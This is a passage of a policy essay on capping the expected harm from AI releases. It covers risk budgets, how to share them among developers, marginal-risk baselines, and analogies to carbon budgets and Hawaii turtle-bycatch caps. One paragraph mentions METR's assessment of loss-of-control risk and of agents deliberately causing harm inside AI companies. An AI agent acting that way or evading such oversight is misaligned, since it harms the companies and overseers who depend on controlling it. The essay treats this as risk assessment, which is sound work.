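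Suppose the budget is a 1% chance of a severe event per year, and the best estimate for each release is 0.1%, which could be off by a factor of ten either way.

| True chance per release | Releases within the budget |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 1 |

A developer that uses its middle estimate for each release will tend to underestimate how much of the budget it has used. If the three values are equally likely, the average chance is 0.37%, almost four times the middle one, and the budget covers only two releases. High values raise the average much more than low values lower it. The human experts' estimates for ransomware followed the same pattern, and their average for total risk was above the middle half of the distribution.

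If a harm estimate could be off by a factor of ten, a cautious developer can count the top of the range against the budget and still make some releases. If the estimate were as uncertain as P_g was, the budget could block every release at the top of the range and would block none at the bottom.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should publish numerical risk estimates even if they are guesses. They reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 and early 2025 and found that none provided for assigning probabilities. They say a company that releases a model has decided that the risk is low enough, so it should publish the figure behind that decision and update it as it learns more. They think superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, and they expect that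 honest figures would make the companies look reckless.

Their argument doesn't depend on that expectation. Campos and colleagues similarly say that developers already set a tolerance through their choice of safeguards, though most outsiders can't tell what it is. Murray and colleagues published their figures so that experts could find where they disagreed. Two experts who both call the risk "significant" may never discover that they disagree. But if one thinks AI will double the number of ransomware gangs and the other thinks it will multiply them by ten, they can look for evidence about gangs.

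The Mars committee's experience supports both sides. Publishing a value for P_g let other scientists challenge it, but the challenges didn't produce a better value, and COSPAR stopped asking for one. The committee also had to choose a single figure because the policy used it to calculate how thoroughly to sterilise a spacecraft. A developer could publish rough estimates without using them to decide releases. For a few years, it could keep running totals of its low, middle and high estimates while still using capability thresholds to decide what to release. It could compare the totals for cyberattacks with reported losses to see which was closest, but it couldn't do this for disasters that have never happened.

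## Dividing one budget among several developers

COSPAR's budget for Mars covered every mission, and each spacefaring nation had a share of it. AI developers have no common budget, so each can look only at its own risk. Suppose society would accept a 1% chance per year of a severe disaster involving AI, and five developers each run a 0.4% chance of causing one. Each developer's risk is well below 1%, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%.

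If one developer halves its risk, the total falls only from 2% to 1.8%. All five would have to halve their risk to bring the total to 1%. A developer that acts alone pays the whole cost of its extra safeguards and may lose customers to the other four, while everyone shares the benefit. Economists call this a commons problem, after the shared pasture that herders overgraze because each one gains from adding a cow and bears only part of the damage.

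### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic gave this problem as its main reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. The old policy held Anthropic's models to an absolute standard, whatever other developers did, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't meet that standard. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

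The industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ most for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. The recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's plan includes research into stronger security, central logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic also says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

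Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Governments had moved slowly. And no company could achieve some safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

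Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where the commons problem is worst.

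Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, agree that the collective action problem is real but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report that the risk is too high won't have the same effect if it also justifies deployment. They also think other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if the problem needs a collective solution.

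Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the update more favourably. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, so the promise to pause was never unconditional. The policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

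Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals. On November 30, 2026, it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. A company can probably withstand a six-week delay, but an open-ended pause would be much harder to sustain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps.

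### Marginal risk and moving baselines

A company in a commons can argue that its own contribution hardly matters. Marginal risk puts a number on that contribution:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the baseline

The result depends heavily on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) measures risk against a world without language models, using historical records of similar attacks. Other assessors use the world as it was in 2023, the developer's previous model, or the best model a competitor already offers. Loss of control has no AI-free baseline, because the danger wouldn't exist without AI.

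*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use. Anthropic's current policy contains both. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons measures a model's help against what a team could do using only the best models of 2023. But when the company justifies a decision partly by marginal risk, it compares the risk from its models with the risk that other AI systems pose anyway, and it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

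#### The case for comparing with rivals

If criminals can already use an equally capable model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm. They may also slow down the more careful developer. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, adds that a baseline fixed in 2023 ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI.

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Even with these restrictions, the least careful company still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards.

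Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that lowering a second model's safeguards adds risk unless a terrorist knows about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both together. The argument for matching a weaker rival fails more clearly for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. Companies also know little about their rivals' safeguards, partly because developers keep some of them secret.

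#### How small steps add up

Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack was 1% in 2023. Three developers take turns releasing models, and a release is acceptable if it raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. Each developer uses the whole allowance.

| Release | Chance after release | Added since the latest rival model | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
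| 4th | 1.46% | 0.13 points | 0.46 points |
| 8th | 2.14% | 0.19 points | 1.14 points |
| 12th | 3.14% | 0.29 points | 2.14 points |
| 24th | 9.85% | 0.90 points | 8.85 points |

Every release passes, but after 24 releases the chance is almost ten times as high. A rule that capped the chance at one percentage point above its 2023 level would have blocked the eighth release.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Here, a limit of 0.1 percentage points per release would slow the climb. The chance would be 3.4% after 24 releases, and it could keep rising without limit as more releases followed.

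According to Ziosi and colleagues, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen call this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises unnoticed because each comparison uses a recent baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the risk grow exponentially.

When risks are high, a developer's marginal risk can also be small because the other developers are dangerous. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2%. Without one of them it would be 96%, so that developer could call its marginal risk 3.2 percentage points. All three could do the same, and their marginal risks would add up to less than a tenth of the total. This contradicts a claim considered in a discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, that with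 three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total.

Companies could make this worse by counting models they only expect rivals to release. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

A fixed total avoids the drift because every release draws on the same allowance. Somebody then has to decide how much each developer gets.

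### Rules for sharing the total

Suppose the total budget is $100 million of expected harm a year, and three developers account for 60%, 30% and 10% of AI use. Last year their expected harms were $50 million, $60 million and $10 million, which together exceed the budget by $20 million.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33 million | $33 million | $33 million |
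| In proportion to use | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| In proportion to last year's harm | $42 million | $50 million | $8 million |

Equal shares are simple, but C gets three times what it needs while A, which serves most of the users, has to cut its harm by a third. A large company could also split itself in two to get another share.

Under shares by use, only B has to improve. This seems fair, because B causes 2.4 times as much harm as A for the same amount of use. But a developer can increase its allowance by adding users, whether or not those users benefit. Shares by revenue have the same problem and give almost nothing to a developer that releases its models for free.

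Shares based on past harm require the same percentage cut from everyone, which may make them easier to agree on. But they reward developers for past carelessness. A regulator could instead give larger shares to developers with good records. That would favour companies that overlook their own incidents, and for rare disasters even an honest clean record is weak evidence of safety.

In an auction, developers bid for units of the budget. The price would show roughly what one more unit is worth to them, which is the shadow price in dollars, and the regulator could use the proceeds to compensate victims. But the richest companies might buy most of the allowance, including units they wanted only to keep away from competitors.

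Whichever of these rules divides the budget, developers can then trade their shares. Suppose avoiding $1 million of expected harm would cost A $200,000 and B $600,000. A can make the cut and sell the $1 million of allowance it frees up to B for $400,000. Each is $200,000 better off, and the total budget stays at $100 million.

Trading also rewards low estimates, because the more a developer underestimates its risk, the more of its share it can sell. Under shares by use, A estimates its expected harm at $50 million and appears to have $10 million to spare. If its true expected harm is $100 million, A is already far over its share, but it can still sell the $10 million to B.

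### Euler allocation

These rules decide how much risk each developer may have. Dividing the existing risk among developers is harder because their losses can overlap or partly offset one another. Banks have the same problem when they divide a portfolio's total risk among trading desks, and one solution is Euler allocation.

Suppose two developers cause losses that vary independently from year to year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from the average, is $30 million for the first developer and $40 million for the second. A bad year for one often coincides with an ordinary year for the other, so the standard deviation of the combined loss is √(30² + 40²) = $50 million, which is less than the $70 million sum of the two standard deviations.

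Euler allocation asks how much the combined risk would grow if one developer's losses grew slightly. If the first developer's losses rise by 1%, the combined standard deviation rises by about $0.18 million. Multiplying by 100 gives a charge of $18 million. The same calculation for the second gives $32 million, so the charges add up to exactly $50 million. In general:

charge for a developer = covariance of its loss with the total loss ÷ standard deviation of the total loss

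Covariance measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

| Method | First developer | Second developer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million |
| Fall in the total if the developer left | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Euler allocation | $18 million | $32 million | $50 million |

The middle row shows each developer's marginal risk, measured against a world in which the other developer already operates. This method leaves $20 million of harm assigned to neither developer.

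The method works only if the risk measure scales in proportion to losses, so that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Standard deviation scales this way, but variance, its square, quadruples when losses double. The same calculation with variance would give charges of 1,800 and 3,200, which add up to 5,000, twice the true total of 2,500. The chance of at least one disaster doesn't scale proportionally either, since it can't exceed 100%, and neither does the measure in Chen's main example of a toll for AI agents.

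Standard deviation isn't ideal for harm, because it ignores the average loss and is a poor guide to the worst years. Expected shortfall also scales with size, and under it each developer's charge is its own average loss in the 5% of cases where the developers' combined loss is highest.

Either way, a regulator has to know how closely the developers' losses are correlated. If one trick defeats both companies' safeguards and their losses rise and fall in step, the combined standard deviation is $70 million. The first developer's charge then rises from $18 million to $30 million, although its own losses haven't changed. This gives developers a reason to avoid sharing weaknesses, but a company could also exceed its allowance because of something a rival did. Rare disasters provide hardly any data for estimating this correlation.

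### The global carbon budget

Climate policy already has a total budget that nobody has the authority to divide. Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a fixed amount that can still be emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, estimated that amount at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C.

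Countries disagree about how to share the carbon budget because each country's share depends heavily on the rule used. In 2019 the United States produced about 14% of the world's fossil carbon emissions and had about 4% of its people. It would get 70 billion tonnes if shares were based on emissions and about 21 billion if they were based on population. India would get about 35 billion tonnes based on emissions and 89 billion based on population.

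The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and nothing requires the targets to add up to the global carbon budget. The Global Carbon Project reported that by November 2025, continued emissions and new estimates had reduced the remaining budget to about 170 billion tonnes, or around four years of emissions at the current rate.

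Each AI developer chooses the limits in its own safety framework, much as each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, and nobody adds the developers' limits up. Carbon emissions are easier to total than AI harms, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from and governments can estimate emissions from the fuel a country burns.

The European Union's emissions trading system has done better because it has an authority that can set a cap and fine companies that exceed their allowances. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories it covers were about half their 2005 level, though subsidies for renewable energy also helped. At first, governments gave away too many allowances, relying partly on companies' own forecasts, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. A harm budget that relied on developers' forecasts of their own risk could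 also start with too many allowances.

### The race to spend a shared budget

A regulator might leave the budget undivided and let developers draw on it until it runs out. Each developer would then have a reason to release its models early, before rivals used up the allowance. A developer that spent three more months on safeguards might find nothing left. The budget could therefore increase the harm per release while limiting total harm.

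Separate shares remove most of this incentive. A regulator can combine them with a common limit, as US authorities did for the sea turtles that Hawaii's fishing boats catch by accident. Releasing the common allowance in monthly instalments would also help, though developers might then rush to use each instalment at the start of the month.

#### New companies

If existing developers hold the whole budget, a new company can enter only by buying units from its competitors, who may refuse to sell. A regulator could set aside part of the total for newcomers. It would have to check who owns each newcomer, because established companies could create subsidiaries to claim the reserve. Anthropic's policy suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. That makes sense when their models are weak, but a small company with a dangerous model can do as much harm as a large one.

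#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after removing its safeguards. This worst case would count against the developer's share of the harm budget, even though others would modify the model.

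An open-weight release also permanently raises the baseline for every other developer, because nobody can recall the copies. If developers measure marginal risk against whatever is already available, each open release makes the next model look less risky. Tse and colleagues accept marginal comparisons, but they too warn that small increases can compound across releases, and they recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend.

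If a developer releases a model in stages, a regulator could deduct from the developer's share of the harm budget at each stage. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have stopped the release.

#### Foreign developers

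A national regulator can limit what companies sell in its own market, but criminals can still use a foreign model to attack the country's citizens. If a strict budget at home pushes users towards foreign models with weaker safeguards, total harm could rise. The EU faces a similar problem when factories move abroad to avoid its carbon price. It now charges for the carbon emitted in producing certain imports, but it has no comparable way to charge for a cyberattack.

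A country could reserve part of its harm budget for foreign models and give its own developers the rest. Its developers would probably object, because their share would shrink whenever foreign developers became more careless. Anthropic's policy calls for countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence so that no country weakens its own to compete.

### Who could keep the ledger

Developers probably couldn't divide the budget among themselves, even if they trusted one another, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what each sells. They would need a government to set the shares or grant an exemption. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this by voluntary agreement until governments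 take on the role.

Whoever kept the ledger would need to see more than published test results:

- what each model can do, including models that a company uses only internally
- how well its safeguards work, including the ones that the company keeps secret
- how many people use it, and for what
- incidents and near misses at every company
- software, training data and weaknesses that several companies share

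Only an organisation with access to several companies could compile the last item, and without it nobody can tell whether the companies' risks are independent. The organisation could also settle whether a rival's safeguards are weaker, which the companies can't reliably judge themselves. It would hold the whole industry's secrets, so it would be an attractive target for spies.

A shared budget would also need a rule for combining different harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' frameworks mostly cover the acceptability of each risk separately and rarely explain how to judge the total.

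The evaluator METR has begun work that resembles part of this job. It aims to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry (*Progress Report*, 2025). For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and review non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. The report covers the danger of agents deliberately causing harm inside an AI company, and the four companies had a say in which non-public evidence METR could publish. A regulator with a harm budget would need a legal right to the same access at every developer, and the power to refuse a release.

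## What happens when the budget is exhausted

When a harm budget is exhausted, the rules can block a release, stop the activity altogether, restrict certain features or users, require outside approval, charge money for further harm, or enlarge the budget. Blocking a release may not be the option that prevents the most harm.

| Response | What happens to further harm |
|---|---|
| Stop the activity | It ends, except where the harm is already under way |
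| Restrict features or users | It falls if those features or users cause much of it |
| Freeze new releases | Existing systems go on causing it at the same rate |
| Require outside approval | It depends on how strict the approver is |
| Pay for further harm | It falls only where avoiding harm is cheaper than paying |
| Enlarge the budget | It continues, but no longer counts as overspending |

Suppose a developer has used up its budget and must pay $1 for every further $1 of harm, and a new safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm a month. If the safeguard costs $3 million a month, the developer will buy it. If it costs $8 million, the developer will pay the $5 million instead and the harm will continue. The money can compensate victims, but it doesn't prevent the harm. An alert about the overspending, which is the default response in Microsoft's toolkit for AI agents, doesn't prevent harm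 either unless somebody acts on it.

### The Hawaii turtle caps

A swordfish fishery in Hawaii has tried several of these responses since 2004. Its boats set long lines of baited hooks near the surface, and these sometimes hook or entangle loggerhead and leatherback turtles, which US law protects. Officials call each case an interaction and count it whether or not the turtle survives.

The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Amendment 10 to the Fishery Ecosystem Plan* (2020) describes how the fishery reopened in 2004, after a closure that followed lawsuits. Boats had to use new hooks and bait, which cut the rate of interactions by about 90% for loggerhead turtles and 85% for leatherbacks. The whole fleet also shared annual caps of 17 interactions with loggerheads and 16 with leatherbacks. If it reached either cap, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) closed the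 fishery for the rest of the calendar year. NMFS is the federal agency that decides whether to adopt the rules the Council recommends for the region's fisheries.

| Closure date | Reason |
|---|---|
| March 20, 2006 | The fleet reached its cap of 17 loggerheads |
| November 18, 2011 | The fleet reached its cap of 16 leatherbacks |
| May 8, 2018 | A court approved the settlement of a lawsuit; the fleet had caught 33 loggerheads, against a cap that was then 34 |
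| March 19, 2019 | The fleet reached its cap of 17 loggerheads, which the settlement had restored |

NMFS has placed an observer on every trip since 2004, and observers report each turtle by satellite phone. This makes the count much more reliable than any measure of harm that AI developers have. In 2018 the fleet's trade association asked boat owners whether they were catching turtles, and some said no even though reports showed they were, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *Council Tries to Keep Rogue Vessels From Closing Entire Swordfish Fishery*. Even with observers, the fleet exceeded its limit in 2019, with a final count of 20 turtles.

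#### What the closures cost

The 2006 closure came at the height of the season, which runs from October to March. The fleet's revenue that year was $4.0 million, 46% below the average of the years before and after, and its catch was 37% lower. In 2011, when the closure came in November, revenue was only 2% lower and the catch was 9% higher. The Council warns that fishing was already declining by then, which makes the 2011 comparison less reliable.

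The costs differed so much partly because every closure ended on December 31. The one that began in March 2006 lasted more than nine months and the one that began in November 2011 lasted about six weeks, although the fleet had done roughly the same thing each time.

The trade association's director told the Hawaii news site Civil Beat that revenue was about $1.5 million in 2018 and about six times higher in 2009, when the fishery was open all year. The closure can't explain all of that difference. Only 11 boats took part in 2018, compared with 28 in 2009, and the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council attributes the fishery's weak state to poorer catches, fuel prices and a weaker swordfish market, as well as uncertainty about closures.

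#### A few boats and a shared cap

When a fleet reaches a shared cap, careful crews lose out along with careless ones. In 2018, 16% of trips accounted for 58% of the loggerhead turtles caught. Environment Hawai‘i reports that some boats kept fishing in places where they had hooked eight or nine turtles, though in most years a boat might catch one per trip. A crew that moved away would have lost fishing time, while the whole fleet would have shared the benefit.

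The cap also didn't require the fleet to change how or where it fished until the fleet reached it, and neither did any other rule, even if the fleet caught 16 loggerheads in a few weeks.

### The 2020 rule

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* replaced this system in September 2020. The agency had raised the leatherback cap to 26 in 2012, and the new rule lowered it to 16. The rule also removed the fleet-wide loggerhead cap and limited each trip to five loggerheads or two leatherbacks.

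A boat that reaches either limit must return to port and stay there for five days. With travel, it loses at least 7 to 10 days of fishing. If it reaches the limit for the same species twice in a calendar year, it can't fish for swordfish this way for the rest of that year. The following year, its limit for all trips together is five loggerheads or two leatherbacks, depending on which species' limit it reached twice.

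NMFS treated the two species differently because their prospects differed. It estimated that there were 340,000 North Pacific loggerheads, increasing by 2.3% a year, and 175,000 western Pacific leatherbacks, declining by 6.1% a year. NMFS's scientists had used 21 leatherback interactions as an upper estimate for one year, and expected three of them to be fatal. The new leatherback cap was about 25% below that estimate.

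The trip limits were meant to make each boat bear the consequences of its own catches and to act before the total got high. In a simulation based on past trips, a limit of five would have reduced loggerhead interactions in 2018 by 30%. The simulation did not account for any effort by crews to avoid reaching the limit.

#### The objections

NMFS received nearly 100 public comments, most of which supported measures such as the trip limits but opposed removing the loggerhead cap. Some objectors thought the trip limits were too high. A limit of three would have reduced loggerhead interactions in 2018 by 45%. The Council's lawyer had urged the Council to consider carefully whether a limit of five would protect the species. Boats had historically caught five loggerheads on only 2.7% of trips.

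A limit on each trip also sets no limit on the total. The fleet made 30 trips in 2018. If boats had caught four loggerheads on every trip, the total would have been 120 without anyone breaking the rule. That was very unlikely, since NMFS expected an average of about 16 a year and less than a 5% chance of exceeding 36. But if the fleet does exceed 36, NMFS has to reopen its review of the fishery's effects on the species, not close the fishery.

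Objectors also argued that any further deaths could push leatherbacks closer to extinction. In NMFS's own model, the turtles died out around 2110 with the fishery and around 2115 without it. NMFS called the difference inconsequential because it amounted to less than one nesting female by then, and because the model kept the catch constant even when hardly any turtles were left.

The fishing industry, by contrast, considered the leatherback cap unnecessary, since NMFS had found that even 21 interactions a year would not endanger the species. Some commenters warned that closures would lead Americans to buy more swordfish from foreign boats, which might kill more turtles. NMFS accepted that imports could rise but found too little evidence that this would change the number of turtles caught.

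#### Since 2020

The fleet has not reached the leatherback cap of 16 under the new rule. NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles* lists 2 to 11 interactions a year from 2020 to 2025, and 8 by May 27, 2026. This doesn't show that the trip limits work, because the count was below 16 in most earlier years too.

The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025) nevertheless asked the government to remove the leatherback cap and the penalty for boats that reach a trip limit twice. It argued that the penalty does little for turtles, since only one boat had done so in five years, and that a closure would disrupt the market. It also wrote that the fleet had reached 16 leatherbacks only once in 20 years. NOAA's figures show two such years, 2011 and 2014. In 2014 the cap was 26, so the fishery stayed open.

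In March 2026, the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2026) called revising the cap and the trip limits a "close second" among its priorities. That August, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of NMFS, directed regional councils to expand commercial fishing and drop some protections, according to Sturgeon (2026). GreaterGood's petition *Protect Leatherback Sea Turtles From Death And Extinction* says that NOAA is directing the Council to remove the leatherback cap.

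### Stopping an AI model

When NMFS closes the fishery, the boats stop setting hooks, so no more turtles get caught. Freezing an AI developer's releases is more like forbidding the fleet to buy new boats, because the models that used up the budget stay in service. In Google's example policy for software, a release freeze makes sense because new releases cause many of the failures. A freeze does much less to reduce harm from criminals who have learned to misuse a model that is already available.

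A freeze may also block a safer replacement. Suppose the current model causes $10 million of harm a month and its replacement would cause $4 million. Delaying the replacement by three months would add $18 million of harm. A regulator could exempt replacements, much as Google's policy exempts security fixes, but developers would then have reason to describe every new model as safer. The exemption should therefore require an outside assessor to agree that the new model is safer, and the developer to retire the old one. If both stayed in service and people used the new model in addition to the old, the harm could rise to $14 million a month.

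#### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on computers it owns or rents can switch it off within minutes. People who depend on the model then lose a service they may use to run a hospital's records or defend a company against hackers. Other users will switch to a competing model, which may cause as much harm.

Let h be the monthly harm from the model, s the monthly harm from whatever people use instead, and D the one-off harm from the disruption. Over t months:

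harm avoided = (h − s) × t − D

If the model causes $2 million of harm a month, the substitutes cause $1.5 million a month, and the disruption from withdrawal has a one-time cost of $3 million, withdrawal reduces total harm only if it lasts longer than six months. If the substitutes cause more harm than the model, withdrawal increases total harm however long it lasts.

The developer usually has less drastic options. It can remove one feature, such as the ability to act on websites, or limit that feature to customers whose identity it has checked. It can also return users to an earlier model if that model's safeguards still work against current attacks. These measures resemble the trip limits because they affect the uses that cause the most harm and leave the rest alone.

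#### Open weights

No exhaustion rule can remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can slow the spread by taking down its own copy and asking other websites that host the model to do the same. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous abilities will keep the old one. Changing the licence would stop hardly anyone except law-abiding companies from using the model.

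A regulator could still block the developer's next release, which would prevent new harm but not reduce the harm from the old model. It could also require the developer to deposit money for compensating victims before publishing the weights. Neither measure replaces counting the full estimated harm against the budget before the release, because no one can prevent that harm once the weights are public.

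### A scheme with three triggers

A regulator that waits until the budget is gone must choose between a disruptive shutdown and no effective response. Smaller steps could begin earlier. Suppose a developer has a budget of $100 million per calendar year for fraud and hacking carried out with its hosted model. From January to June, $5 million of harm is charged to the budget each month. In July criminals find a way around the safeguards, and the monthly charge rises to $20 million.

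| Budget used | Date if nobody responds | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | End of July | The developer notifies the regulator, identifies the cause and forecasts when the budget will run out |
| 80% | Mid-September | The developer restricts the features and accounts behind most of the harm, and needs outside approval for new releases |
| 100% | Mid-October | The developer withdraws the model, apart from listed essential uses, and needs outside approval to restore it |

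By the end of July, the developer has used 50% of the budget in 58% of the year, so the total doesn't look alarming. But its burn rate in July was 2.4. The forecast required when 50% of the budget has been used is meant to reveal rates like this.

At 80%, the developer has $20 million left for three and a half months, so it has to bring the charges below:

remaining budget ÷ remaining time = $20 million ÷ 3.5 = $5.7 million a month

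If limiting the hacking-related features to verified customers cuts the charges to $5 million a month, total charges for the year come to $97.5 million and the developer never has to withdraw the model. If the restriction only halves the charges, the budget runs out in mid-November. If the developer does nothing, the total reaches $150 million by the end of the year.

The listed essential uses might include hospitals and emergency services, where suddenly withdrawing the model could do more harm than leaving it in use. The regulator would have to draw up the list in advance, because many customers would claim to be essential once they were about to lose access. Any harm from these uses after mid-October could count against the following year's budget.

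The triggers have to be set lower if charges are recorded late. With a delay of one month, the accounts would show $80 million when the true total was $100 million. A loss-triggered circuit breaker was ineffective in the simulation of purchasing agents for the same reason. To act when the true total reaches 80% of the budget, the regulator would have to set the second trigger at 60%. No set of triggers helps if one attack uses the whole budget in a day.

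### Raising the limit when it binds

A limit is easy for the rule-maker to keep in place until somebody reaches it. Then companies lose money and customers complain, and the rule-maker can end both problems by raising the limit. If companies expect the limit to be raised, they have less reason to stay within it.

The loggerhead cap changed repeatedly. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) had raised it from 17 to 46 by 2011, when a federal court ordered it back to 17, according to the agency's *Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries; Hawaii-Based Shallow-set Longline Fishery; Court Order* (2011). In 2012 NMFS raised the cap to 34. Conservation groups sued, an appeals court rejected the scientific finding behind the increase, and a settlement restored the cap of 17 from 2019. The fleet reached that cap in March 2019. By September 8, 2020, the fleet had caught 13 loggerheads, and the peak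 season was about to begin. NMFS waived the usual 30-day delay so that its rule abolishing the cap could take effect immediately, explaining that the fleet would otherwise probably exceed 17 and face an "unnecessary and disruptive" closure.

This looks like a regulator removing a limit because it was about to bind, but the Council had first favoured removing the caps in October 2017, before the surge in loggerhead interactions. The evidence had also changed since 2004, when scientists expected the loggerhead population to shrink. Rule-makers need a way to correct a limit that turns out to be wrong, but they can also use it to avoid a sound limit.

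#### Silent changes to safety frameworks

AI developers write the limits in their own safety frameworks and can revise them at any time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell readers what they have changed. It collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or the response required when a model crossed that threshold.

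For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision, and Zhu checked it for each of 392 material changes. By the strict measure, which counts a change as silent unless a reader of the account would learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction, 64% of the changes were silent. By the lenient measure, which counts a change as silent only if the account doesn't mention that type of commitment at all, 30% were. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account.

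Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% loosened the commitment by weakening it, removing it or moving it to another document. This percentage excludes the 173 new commitments that developers added. By the strict measure, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind removed the illustrative figure of doubling the 2020–2024 pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, while describing the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

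Anthropic has published redlines, which mark every change in the text, for five of its seven revisions. Zhu traced one redline and found that it showed all five material changes. But Anthropic didn't publish one for its largest revision, which dropped its promise to pause regardless of its competitors. The announcement explained that decision at length, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict measure.

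These percentages are less certain than they look. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, though they agreed much better on the lenient measure. Leaving a change out of a summary also doesn't prove that the developer meant to hide it, because whoever writes the summary may describe only the changes they consider important.

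A developer that wrote a harm budget into such a framework could loosen the budget without changing its stated size. Halving the amount deducted for each incident would have the same effect as doubling the budget, and so would halving the period that the same budget covers. Readers would probably notice an increase from $100 million to $200 million, but they could easily miss a new definition of an incident.

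### Who could hold the limit

Existing law requires developers to explain their revisions but not to list them. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to record how and why the framework changed in a changelog, and to get the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. The share of silent changes was 67% in revisions after California's law took effect and 60% in earlier ones, but there are too few revisions to tell whether the law made a difference.

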